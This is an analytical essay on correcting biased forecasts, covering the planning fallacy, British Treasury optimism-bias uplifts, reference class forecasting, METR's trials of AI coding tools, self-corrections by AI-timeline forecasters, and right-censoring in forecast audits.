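The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this by asking 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted within two semesters had expected to take 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. On average, they had predicted 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date.

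The table also shows the results for other tasks, with times counted from the day of the estimate.

| Task | Average estimate | Average actual time | Actual ÷ estimate | Finished in the estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 30% |
| Coursework | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 1.8 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 1.8 | 43% |
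| Coursework, with the deadline stated first | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 1.2 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.2 | 29% |

The estimates were too early in every row, but by different amounts. Multiplying by 1.8, the correction suggested by the first coursework experiment, would have raised the average estimate in the second from 6.0 days to 11, when the work took 7.1. This would have made the bias more than three times as large and reversed its direction.

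The averages for actual time leave out work that students hadn't finished when the records ended. If the four missing theses took at least 200 days each, the average for all 37 was at least 71 days.

Students mostly ignored their past delays. When Buehler and colleagues asked them to think aloud while estimating, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and only 1% were about past problems. Most could remember missing an earlier estimate when asked, but they blamed their own lateness on more temporary and specific causes than they did a friend's. Someone who blames a delay on a one-off problem, such as a broken printer, has no reason to allow for another delay in the next estimate.

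### Less bias, but no smaller misses

The worst-case thesis estimates show what a correction might do. They were 43% longer on average than the students' best guesses and removed about two thirds of the bias. But their average error, ignoring direction, was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses. The longer estimates were more accurate for the few students who finished very late, but less accurate for the many who finished within five or ten days of their best guess.

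Squared error is more favourable to the worst-case estimates because it counts large misses more heavily. The test statistics in Buehler and colleagues imply that the best guesses had a scatter of about 36 days around a bias of 22 days, so bias made up only about a quarter of their mean squared error. The worst-case estimates did about 14% better than the best guesses on this measure. They would suit a planner who mainly fears long delays, but not one who wants the smallest typical miss.

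In the tutorial experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the bias. One group estimated when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished similar work. This had little effect, and they still finished a day later than they estimated, on average. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. Their bias almost disappeared, and their estimated and actual times both averaged 7.0 days. But their estimates were still off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the first group, because some estimates were now too late instead of too early.

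Mechanically adjusting the students' estimates to match their past records would have overcorrected them. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before deadlines, which implied that they would finish the tutorial in about nine days, but they took less than seven. Buehler and colleagues don't know why the students finished this task faster than the ones they remembered.

Other information, such as a deadline, can improve an estimate more than a correction factor can. In the first coursework experiment, students with a deadline expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, and their deadlines were 12.9 days away on average. Predicting that each student would finish at the deadline would have been about two days too late on average, whereas the students' own estimates were about five days too early. Deadlines also predicted which students would finish first far better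 than coursework estimates did, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.36.

### Short tasks and long tasks

Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimate that of longer tasks, up to 15 minutes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed estimates of working time and found that underestimation was common in engineering studies but not in psychology experiments.

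The point at which overestimates turn into underestimates also moves. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an experiment in which people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had appeared. They underestimated an interval of 847 milliseconds when it was the longest in the session, but overestimated it a week later when it was the shortest.

Regression towards the mean can make people appear to underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones, even when their estimates have no overall bias. Suppose that actual and estimated times are both typically one hour and vary equally widely. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.6, then tasks that took four hours had a typical estimate of 4^0.6 hours, or 2.3 hours, and tasks that took 15 minutes had a typical estimate of 26 minutes.

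Sorting the same tasks by their estimates reverses the pattern. Tasks estimated at four hours typically took 2.3 hours, and those estimated at 15 minutes typically took 26 minutes. This happens because unusually long actual times are partly due to bad luck that the estimates couldn't include, while unusually long estimates are partly due to mistakes that don't affect how long the tasks take.

In real studies, too, the result depends on how tasks are sorted. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a comparison of 13 studies. All seven that measured a task's size by its actual time or cost found more underestimation of larger tasks, while those that used the predicted time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. But the effect isn't purely statistical, because some experimenters set the size themselves, for example by choosing how many sheets of paper people had to count, and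 still found more optimism about larger tasks.

A person correcting an estimate knows the estimate but not the outcome, so only sorting by estimate is useful. In the one-hour example, the right correction factor is 0.57 for a four-hour estimate, 1 for a one-hour estimate and 1.7 for a 15-minute estimate, so no single factor suits all three. These factors correspond to a Mincer-Zarnowitz line with a slope of 0.6.

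The same effect further distorts collections of famous forecasting errors. People who start from slow developments, such as fusion power, will tend to find forecasts that were too early, and the reverse is true for people who start from events that came quickly.

The way someone asks for an estimate can matter as much as the length of the task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which software professionals estimated a small task at 45 hours when answering in hours and at the equivalent of 88 when answering in days. In another, the median estimate for a task was 160 hours. It rose to 300 when the professionals heard that the customer expected 800 hours and fell to 60 when the customer's figure was four, even though they were told to ignore it. A correction factor of two calculated from estimates in hours would have been wrong for estimates of the same work in days.

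### Kahneman and Tversky's corrective procedure

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report better known in its 1979 version, proposed a correction that varies with the case and with how well the forecaster can predict. Their example is a publisher estimating how many copies a book will sell:

1. Choose a reference class, such as books of the same type.
2. Find or estimate the range of outcomes in that class. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
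3. Make an estimate from what you know about this book. Suppose it is 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales, as a correlation between 0 and 1. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough figure is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.
5. Keep that fraction of the distance between the estimate and the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

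The correction reduces this estimate by 27%. For a book that the publisher expects to sell 2,000 copies, the same procedure raises the estimate by 40%, to 2,800. Both estimates would become 4,000 if the publisher's impressions were unrelated to sales, and neither would change if the impressions predicted sales perfectly.

The rough figure in step 4 can make the correction too strong. If estimates and sales follow a normal distribution, someone who orders 80% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.81, which gives an estimate of 10,500 copies instead of 8,800. Step 5 also removes only part of any bias that all the estimates share. If the publisher overestimates every book by 1,000 copies, the procedure corrects for just 400 of those copies.

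Correcting the 2026 machine forecast for 2040 could make the date later or earlier. Suppose the logarithms of forecast and actual waits have a correlation of 0.5. If comparable machines typically took 28 years from the same stage, the 14-year wait becomes about 20 years, which moves the date to 2046. If they typically took seven years, the wait becomes about ten years and the date moves to about 2036.

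Choosing comparable machines is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky say that some problems, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia, are so nearly unique that the forecaster has little relevant past data. They partly solve this by predicting a percentage overrun instead of a cost, because projects that differ greatly in cost may have similar percentage overruns. Governments later built on this idea for public works, and the waiting-time ratio applies it to dates.

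Kahneman and Tversky also explain that people who add a margin for delays usually add too little because they start from their original estimate and stay too close to it. This is an argument for a larger margin, but they offered their own procedure as a suggestion for better practice and hadn't tested it systematically.

### METR's trials of AI coding tools

Experts can also be wrong about how much a technology that already exists will help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that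 AI had cut their time by 20%.

Outside experts did worse than the developers. The 34 economists predicted a 39% time saving, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers misjudged the tool's effect even after using it for months, but they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

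Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, the projects were large, and the AI was unreliable enough that developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. The result might not apply to someone starting a small new project.

Benchmark forecasters were making the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. The trial tested AI tools from February to June 2025, and in July AI reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard, which the Persuasion Tournament's experts had thought unlikely. Raising every forecast about AI would have improved the experts' forecasts but made the forecasts of time saved even worse.

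The follow-up trial shows how quickly a measured error can go out of date. METR began it in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). If the returning developers had again expected to save 24%, a correction from the first trial would have changed their forecast to a 19% slowdown. The corrected forecast would have missed the new result by 37 percentage points, and the raw forecast by six.

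The new result is unreliable because developers chose which tasks to submit before the coin flip. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. These choices removed some of the cases where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers also worked on other tasks while AI agents ran, which made their time hard to measure.

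*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and developers, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. METR (2026) also surveyed AI users, but warns that respondents, like the developers in the first trial, find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

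### Estimating your own work and other people's

Most people who forecast technology won't build it themselves, so they may not commit the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about someone doing the computer tutorial, including that person's own estimate, and asked when the person would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, but the actual average was 6.8. The students doing the work had underestimated how long they would take, but lengthening the observers' forecasts, as the planning fallacy seems to recommend, would have made them worse.

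Buehler and colleagues don't expect observers to always be too cautious. These observers paid more attention to the students' past delays, which happened to be a poor guide to this task. But the difference between observers and students suggests keeping forecasts by a project's own managers, such as the schedules for ITER or NASA's SLS rocket, separate from forecasts by outsiders.

Experience with the task also matters. In *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2007) found that people did not underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them. The researchers suggest that people underestimate familiar tasks partly because they remember them as shorter than they were. This cause may not apply to forecasts of new inventions, since forecasters have no memory of a machine like that being invented.

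The students also knew that their tasks were possible and roughly what remained to be done, and they could work harder as a deadline approached. Bhabha knew neither of these things about fusion in 1955, and physicists could not make his 20-year forecast come true just by working longer hours.

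## Corrections already in use

Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing each project with the outcomes of similar ones, but hadn't tested the idea. In 2003 the British government made a version of it compulsory. Planners of large public projects must increase their estimates by a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on the type of project. Some AI forecasters also correct their own forecasts, though they have far fewer past cases to work from.

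### Where the Treasury's percentages come from

The Treasury took its figures from a study it had commissioned, Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, looked at 80 projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information on 50 of them, all costing more than £40 million. It calculated how far each project's actual cost and duration exceeded the estimates in its business case, the document used to seek approval. A project due to take 100 weeks that took 154 overran by 54%, a waiting-time ratio of 1.54.

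Officials call this overrun "optimism bias". Park (2021) notes in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the Treasury uses the term for the size of the overrun, whatever its cause, while other writers use it for a psychological tendency.

HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives a range of corrections for each type of project. Planners start at the top of the range and move down as they deal with the problems that caused past overruns. The table compares these ranges with the averages Mott MacDonald found for conventionally funded projects.

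| Project type | Average overrun in duration | Official range | Average overrun in cost | Official range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1–4% | 24% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2–39% | 51% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 34% | 1–20% | 44% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 15% | 3–25% | 66% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 10–54% | 214% | 10–200% |

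The category closest to new technology is equipment and development, which covers manufactured equipment, software and "leading edge projects". Its cost figure is very weak because, as Mott MacDonald acknowledges, a single project greatly affected the average. For example, if four projects each overran by 50% and a fifth by 870%, the average would be 214%. A planner who added 214% to the next estimate would more than triple the budget, when it probably needed to rise by only 50%.

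The duration figures for civil engineering are partly a matter of judgement. Standard projects had overrun by 34% and non-standard ones by 15%, though Mott MacDonald expected non-standard projects to overrun more. The official upper figures follow the expected order, with 20% for standard projects and 25% for non-standard ones. Mott MacDonald says it adjusted its results for recent changes in how the government buys and manages projects.

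The duration figures also exclude delays before design and construction begin, so a project that starts two years late and then takes as long as planned has an overrun of zero. Mott MacDonald also measured the time from business case to completion but didn't publish the results, partly because some projects could spend over ten years in preparation, which would make their percentage overruns unrealistically small. For a new technology that nobody has started to build, the wait before design and construction may be most of what a forecaster has to predict.

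HM Treasury shows how to apply the duration uplift with the example of a specialist hospital that planners expect to take 28 months:

1. Add the full 39% for a non-standard building, which gives 38.9 months.
2. List the causes of past overruns that the planners have dealt with. Here they have chosen an experienced contractor, reused a proven design and checked the site and the demand. They have also fixed 40% of the usual faults in the business case.
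3. Add up the share of past overruns that these causes explain, which is about 24%.
4. Reduce the uplift by that share, from 39% to about 30%. The estimate falls to 36.3 months.

By the time the government awards the contract, the uplift should ideally have fallen to 2%, giving a forecast of 28.6 months. The correction is therefore fixed only at the start, and the Treasury wants someone independent to verify the improvements before planners reduce it.

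This system is still in force. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) requires planners to raise their estimates of costs and timeframes, using their own organisation's record if it has one. Otherwise they can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013). In one example, a £100 million civil engineering project starts with an uplift of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This reduces the uplift to £36 million and brings the total, including the £10 million, to £146 million. The 66% is Mott MacDonald's figure from 2002, so planners today may be correcting their estimates with an average from the 1980s and 1990s.

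### Reading an uplift from past overruns

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), written for the Department for Transport, replaced the generic cost figures for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. It used reference class forecasting, in which you collect the overruns of similar past projects and decide how sure you want to be of staying within budget. To be 80% sure, you find the overrun that 80% of those projects stayed within and add it to your estimate.

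Of 172 road projects, half overran by 15% or less, and 80% overran by 32% or less. A planner who estimates £100 million for a road would therefore budget £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80% chance. The corresponding increases are 40% and 57% for railways, and 23% and 55% for bridges and tunnels.

Only the 50% figure corrects the estimate of the road's cost, while the 80% figure is a precaution. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% figure mainly for organisations with many projects, which can use savings on one to cover overruns on another.

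Flyvbjerg's procedure adds the same percentage to every estimate in the class, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's can move an estimate up or down. In principle, planners can then decide that their project is more or less risky than usual, but Flyvbjerg warns that this judgement may bring back the original bias.

Flyvbjerg didn't have enough data in 2004 to produce uplifts for duration. In 2018, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues used data from 200 past nuclear projects to produce them for a planned Swiss nuclear waste repository (*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*). The last column applies their uplifts to a 20-year plan.

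| Chance of finishing in time | Extra time needed | A 20-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 20 years |
| 20% | 20% | 24 years |
| 50% | 40% | 28 years |
| 80% | 104% | 41 years |
| 90% | 145% | 49 years |

Just under 80% of the projects finished within twice the planned time. Doubling a nuclear schedule is therefore a reasonable precaution, but as a best guess it would usually give a date that was too late.

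A correction helps here because the bias is large compared with the scatter. The median log error is 0.34. If the log errors follow a bell curve, the scatter is also about 0.34, so bias accounts for roughly half of the mean squared error. By the break-even rule, two independent past cases would be enough to justify a correction.

It is less clear that these are the right projects to compare with the Swiss plan, because 177 of the 200 are nuclear power stations and only 23 are waste stores. Budzier and colleagues combined the two groups because they found no significant difference between them, but with so few waste stores they could easily have missed one. The medians are more reassuring, at 40% for power stations and 40% or 41% for the two kinds of store. Even so, the Swiss plan has no adequate precedent.

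The record also covers only finished or nearly finished projects. A cancelled reactor has no final overrun, so the 40% is an estimate of how late a project will be if someone completes it. A forecaster who applied it to a new technology would still need to estimate separately the chance that the technology never arrives.

### Did the British uplifts work?

Park compared 39 British transport projects, approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, with Mott MacDonald's 50 older projects. The average cost overrun was 38% in the older group and 5% in the newer one. Of the newer projects, 62% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 50% chance of doing so. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners hadn't used reference classes. Only 53% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

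The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the effect of the uplifts, because the two groups differ in several ways. Mott MacDonald measured most overruns from early business cases, while Park measured them from the approval of construction, when the designs were complete. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, put the average overrun on roads at 48% from the first business case, 25% from the second and 22% from the third. A later starting point could therefore explain between 3 and 26 points of the 33-point fall, depending on which early business cases Mott MacDonald used.

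The types of project also changed. Of Park's 39 British projects, 35 were roads, while the older group included hospitals, prisons and the equipment project with the enormous overrun. Park's budgets included allowances for risk, but Mott MacDonald sometimes couldn't tell whether the older budgets did. Park's sample also excludes projects approved after 2003 that were still unfinished in 2019, which are likely to include some of the worst delays.

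The newer projects, taken alone, are better evidence. Of the 39, 24 stayed within their uplifted budgets. If each budget had an even chance of being enough, a count at least that high would occur about one time in ten, so the result is consistent with budgets that were about right. But the budgets were still a poor guide to what any one project would cost, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, so bias accounted for less than 2% of the remaining mean squared error.

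The American comparison gives some support to the idea that the uplifts helped. Park raised the British budgets to the level that should have a 70% chance of being enough, to match the American ones. British projects then came in 5% under budget on average, and American projects 8% over. The difference was statistically significant for all projects together but not for roads alone. Park had no American figures from before 2003, so the study can't show whether the two countries' results diverged after Britain introduced the uplifts.

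None of this tests a correction to dates. The Treasury's rule covers duration as well as cost, but the Department for Transport applied its uplifts only to cost.

Ten years after the uplifts began, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) still found "endemic over-optimism" in decisions to commit to projects across government. This judgement was based on many earlier audits and didn't measure the uplifts themselves, so road budgets may still have improved.

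### New data and an outside review

Budzier and Flyvbjerg are directors of Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that updated the transport figures in 2020. The firm had far more data than Flyvbjerg had used in 2004, including some on schedules. The table gives overruns in duration, measured from the final business case.

| Project type | Projects | Median overrun | Average overrun | 80% of projects overran by no more than |
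|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 133 | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 20% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 17% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% |
| IT, Britain only | 36 | 51% | 78% | 140% |

Doubling the planned duration would be more than enough for at least 80% of the projects in every row except the last. If used as a best guess of how long the projects would take, the doubled duration would be far too long for most of them.

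The two IT rows show how much the correction depends on the choice of reference class. Half the IT projects worldwide finished on time or early, while the typical British one took 50% longer than planned. A British department that expects a software project to take two years could leave the estimate alone or raise it to three years, depending on which row it uses. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a reference class, and the British row only just meets that minimum. The typical British overrun is also close to the Treasury's old figure of 54%.

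The department asked for a review of the update. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) found the analysis rigorous on the whole and its recommendations plausible, but they couldn't reproduce the analysis because the data were confidential. Although the method had been in official use for 17 years, they still asked for basic evidence that it predicts new cases. They recommended an out-of-sample test, in which the firm would calculate uplifts from some of the projects and check them on the rest. They also thought the firm should support its claims by comparing predictions made since 2004 with what the projects actually cost.

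De Reyck and colleagues also doubted particular figures. The Treasury's uplift for IT costs goes up to 200%, but the average overrun in the new data is 69%, even when measured from the first business case. They think the old figure "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)". In the spreadsheet that came with the update, they found several values for different categories that matched to 13 decimal places. Some of the differences between stages also look too regular. For six of the seven types of project, the average cost overrun is 26 or 27 percentage points higher at the first business case than at the last, which suggests the firm applied one general adjustment instead of measuring each type separately.

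The reviewers also disagreed with the firm about which average to use. Oxford Global Projects suggested the median as the low end of a contingency budget, while De Reyck and colleagues preferred the mean, because a department with many projects has to pay for the few enormous overruns, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median. This argument works for money because savings on one project can pay for overruns on another. It is weaker for dates, since one machine arriving early doesn't usually make up for another arriving late.

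Evidence from other countries is mostly favourable but mixed. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method:

- In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design was complete. Afterwards, simple regression did better.
- A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing need for it, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
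- A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that it would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

The hydropower result shows that a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to better decisions, because a correction that raises the expected cost of every dam also makes the good ones look worse.

Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Some of the critics Cantarelli and colleagues cite blame complexity, changes of plan and ordinary error more than bias, and point out that estimators can also be too cautious. This disagreement matters less to someone who only wants a more accurate estimate. Even if every planner is rational, an uplift based on past additions will still help if clients keep adding to their projects at the same rate, but it will stop helping if they start to fix their requirements earlier.

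### Planners who expect an uplift

A planner who knows that the Treasury will raise an estimate can submit a lower one. Suppose a road will cost £138 million and its supporters want the official figure to be £100 million. If the Treasury applies an uplift of 38%, they can submit £72 million instead of £100 million. The Treasury then raises the estimate to £100 million, and the road still overruns by 38%. Park cites this objection and the related worry that managers will spend a larger budget simply because it is there.

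Kahneman told Park that reference classes should reduce deliberate distortion as well as honest error, provided an independent body does the checking, because the forecast comes directly from past results. Flyvbjerg was more doubtful, having written in 2006 that the method had little potential where politics was the main cause of the error. Kahneman's argument works best for a forecast made without the planner's figure, such as one based on what past roads cost per kilometre. A percentage uplift multiplies the planner's figure, so the planner can still influence the result.

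Park's results suggest that planners didn't cancel out the whole uplift, since the budgets of the 39 British projects were about right on average. But if managers spent the extra money just because they had it, the budgets would look accurate even though the roads could have cost less. Flyvbjerg had warned in 2004 that generous budgets might weaken cost control. To reduce both problems, he recommended independent appraisal and making local authorities pay part of any overrun.

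A direct test would compare planners' estimates before any uplift with final costs, year by year. If planners had been lowering their estimates to offset the uplift, these overruns would have grown after 2003. Oxford Global Projects removed risk allowances from its cost estimates, but it combined roads completed over several decades. De Reyck and colleagues understood that the firm had also studied changes over time, and they asked it to report any trend.

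### AI forecasters who correct themselves

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and one of the scenario's authors now adjusts its dates by assuming a 75% pace. In the scenario, an AI that programs better than any human arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, this would take about 31 months, until about November 2027. The group's range gives dates from about May 2027 to January 2028.

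This correction rests on one scenario and about a year of events, so it would be weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. It is more useful for the scenario's own later dates, because whatever the authors misjudged about 2025 probably affected those dates too. It is not more useful for the dates they gave in 2026, because by then they knew how the first year had gone.

The scenario also speeds up over time because AI takes over more of the research. Rescaling every date by 75% assumes that this acceleration will fall short by the same proportion as the progress already measured. If AI speeds up research less than in the scenario, the gap will widen.

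Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, corrected the forecast of his own model, which gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best programmers. He put his own median at 2030 to allow for errors in the model that he hadn't found, and later judged that he had been right to do so. He based that judgment on the model's faults, because the forecast date was still years away and its accuracy couldn't yet be checked.

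Unknown errors justify a later median date only if there is reason to think that such models tend to leave out obstacles more than sources of speed. If a model is as likely to be twice too fast as twice too slow, its range should be wider but its median should not change. Lifland's previous correction, after the MATH result, was toward earlier dates.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours for METR's task length was a correction towards faster progress, since it was one and a half times what the trend since 2019 implied. If METR's November tasks are comparable with the old ones, that correction was about the right size, and her later increase to over 100 hours was much too large.

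Cotra had also produced one of the best-known long-range AI forecasts. In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, starting from biological quantities such as the computing power of a human brain and the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution. She then estimated when someone would be able to afford that much, given rising budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. This "biological anchors" method gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

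The largest known error, which Alexander pointed out, was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year instead of 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at the slower rate and just over six at the faster one.

How much correcting the algorithm input changes the final date depends on the other inputs. Suppose the model needs a fixed total increase in effective computation, and that larger budgets and cheaper chips together add 60% a year. The correction would then cut a 30-year wait to 14 years. If budgets and chips add 200% a year instead, it would cut the wait only to about 19 years. Someone who had halved the forecast in 2020 would have got 2035, close to the first result, but nobody had used the method before, so they had no track record from which to know that halving was right.

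### Past cases, independence and checking

The British and AI corrections differ most in the number of past cases behind them.

| Correction | Past cases | How independent they are | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British transport uplifts | 252 projects in 2004 | many sites, countries and years | outside reviewers, without access to the data |
| Pace of AI 2027 | one scenario | one team, about one year | the scenario's authors |
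| Lifland's allowance for model errors | none; a judgement | not applicable | Lifland |
| Cotra's task-length forecast | a few recent trends | one measure, one AI boom | Cotra, using METR's results |

The 252 transport projects aren't fully independent either. Many British roads had the same government client, and prices and methods changed for all of them at once. If the errors of any two of the 172 road projects have a correlation of 0.05, the 172 projects provide only as much evidence as about 18 independent ones.

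Eighteen is still more than enough for roads, where the break-even number is only two if we estimate bias and scatter from Flyvbjerg's two uplifts and assume that log errors follow a bell curve. Road builders have usually built similar roads before, so their estimates are fairly consistent even when they are too low. AI forecasters have no similar past inventions to work from, and their errors have varied much more.

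The AI 2027 correction is based on progress at 75% of the predicted pace, which is a bias of 0.29 in log error. If a new scenario had a scatter of 0.5 in log error, the correction would have to be based on four independent past scenarios to reduce expected error. With a scatter of 1, it would need 13. Only one scenario has been graded in this way, so lengthening every new AI scenario by a third isn't justified.

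The AI forecasters' corrections are easier to check than the British ones. The forecasters published their original forecasts, and Lifland gave his model's date alongside his corrected one, so anyone can later score both. In Britain, reviewers couldn't see the data behind the 2020 uplifts, and Park couldn't re-examine the projects from before 2003, because the government keeps such records for only about six years after the last entry.

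## How to derive and test a correction

The experts who reviewed the British uplifts asked for a test on projects that weren't used to set the percentages. Anyone can run such a test on technology forecasts, but they have to make most of the choices before looking at any errors.

1. Name the source and the version, such as "median answers in years from the 2016 survey", and copy out its raw forecasts.
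2. Fix the reference class and write down what would count as each event.
3. Choose the form of the rule (a shift in years, a factor on the wait, a change of pace or a change in odds) and the score that will judge it.
4. Collect every forecast in the class, including those whose events haven't happened.
5. Set aside at least one whole field or era.
6. Estimate the correction from the rest and shrink it to suit the number of independent cases.
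7. On the cases you set aside, compare the corrected forecasts with the raw ones and with a simple trend.
8. If the rule passes, publish the raw and corrected forecasts together, along with the conditions for dropping the rule.

A correction needs to specify whose forecasts it adjusts, because groups disagree about the same event. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so no single correction factor can be right for all three.

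The method of averaging can also change the factor. AI Futures Project first estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group reasonably prefers 65% because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. But the three figures imply multiplying the scenario's waiting times by 1.5, 1.3 or 1.2, and a reader who chose a factor after seeing the results could justify any of the three.

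A bad scoring rule can favor biased forecasts. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 product failures and gave three forecasters the same information. One used it correctly, one predicted failures too early and one predicted them too late. Two standard scoring rules ranked the correct forecaster first. A third, which rewards a high forecast probability density at the time of failure, ranked the too-early forecaster first.

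### Ten forecasts, four still open

Suppose a source made ten forecasts at the end of 2006, and you audit them at the end of 2026. (The figures are invented.)

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| E | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| F | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| G | 30 | over 20 | over 0.67 |
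| H | 25 | over 20 | over 0.8 |
| I | 10 | over 20 | over 2 |
| J | 5 | over 20 | over 4 |

The six events that happened have a geometric mean ratio of 0.5. If you drop the other four, the correction you derive will halve every forecast wait.

Statisticians who study how long patients or machines last have the same problem, since some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this right-censoring and describes it as the most common kind of incomplete record. The Kaplan-Meier method keeps each open case in the count for as long as you have watched it. You work up through the ratios and track the share of forecasts still open:

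- At 0.2, one event in ten has happened, so 90% are open. The events at 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 take this to 80%, 70% and 60%.
- G and H then leave the count, because you have watched them only as far as 0.67 and 0.8.
- At 1, four forecasts are left and one of their events happens. The share still open is now 60% × 3/4, or 45%.

The share first falls below half at a ratio of 1, so the median ratio is 1 and the raw forecasts need no correction.

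An accelerated failure time model gives a similar answer. It assumes that one factor stretches or shrinks every wait, which is what a fixed correction on the wait also assumes:

log of the ratio = μ + σ × random error

Each event that happened contributes the probability density of its ratio. Each open forecast contributes the probability that its ratio exceeds the minimum in the table. You multiply the ten contributions and look for the values of μ and σ that make the product largest. With bell-shaped errors these are 0.11 and 1.27, for a typical ratio of 1.1. (Treating each minimum as if it were the actual wait gives 0.76, which is still too low.)

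Dropping the open cases also reduces the scatter of the log errors, from 1.3 for the full set to 0.8 for the remaining six, so the wrong factor appears well supported. Shrinkage does not correct the factor enough. If true biases vary between fields with a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinkage raises the factor only from 0.5 to 0.61, which still moves the machine forecast from 2040 to 2034. The same shrinkage applied to the full record leaves the date at about the end of 2040.

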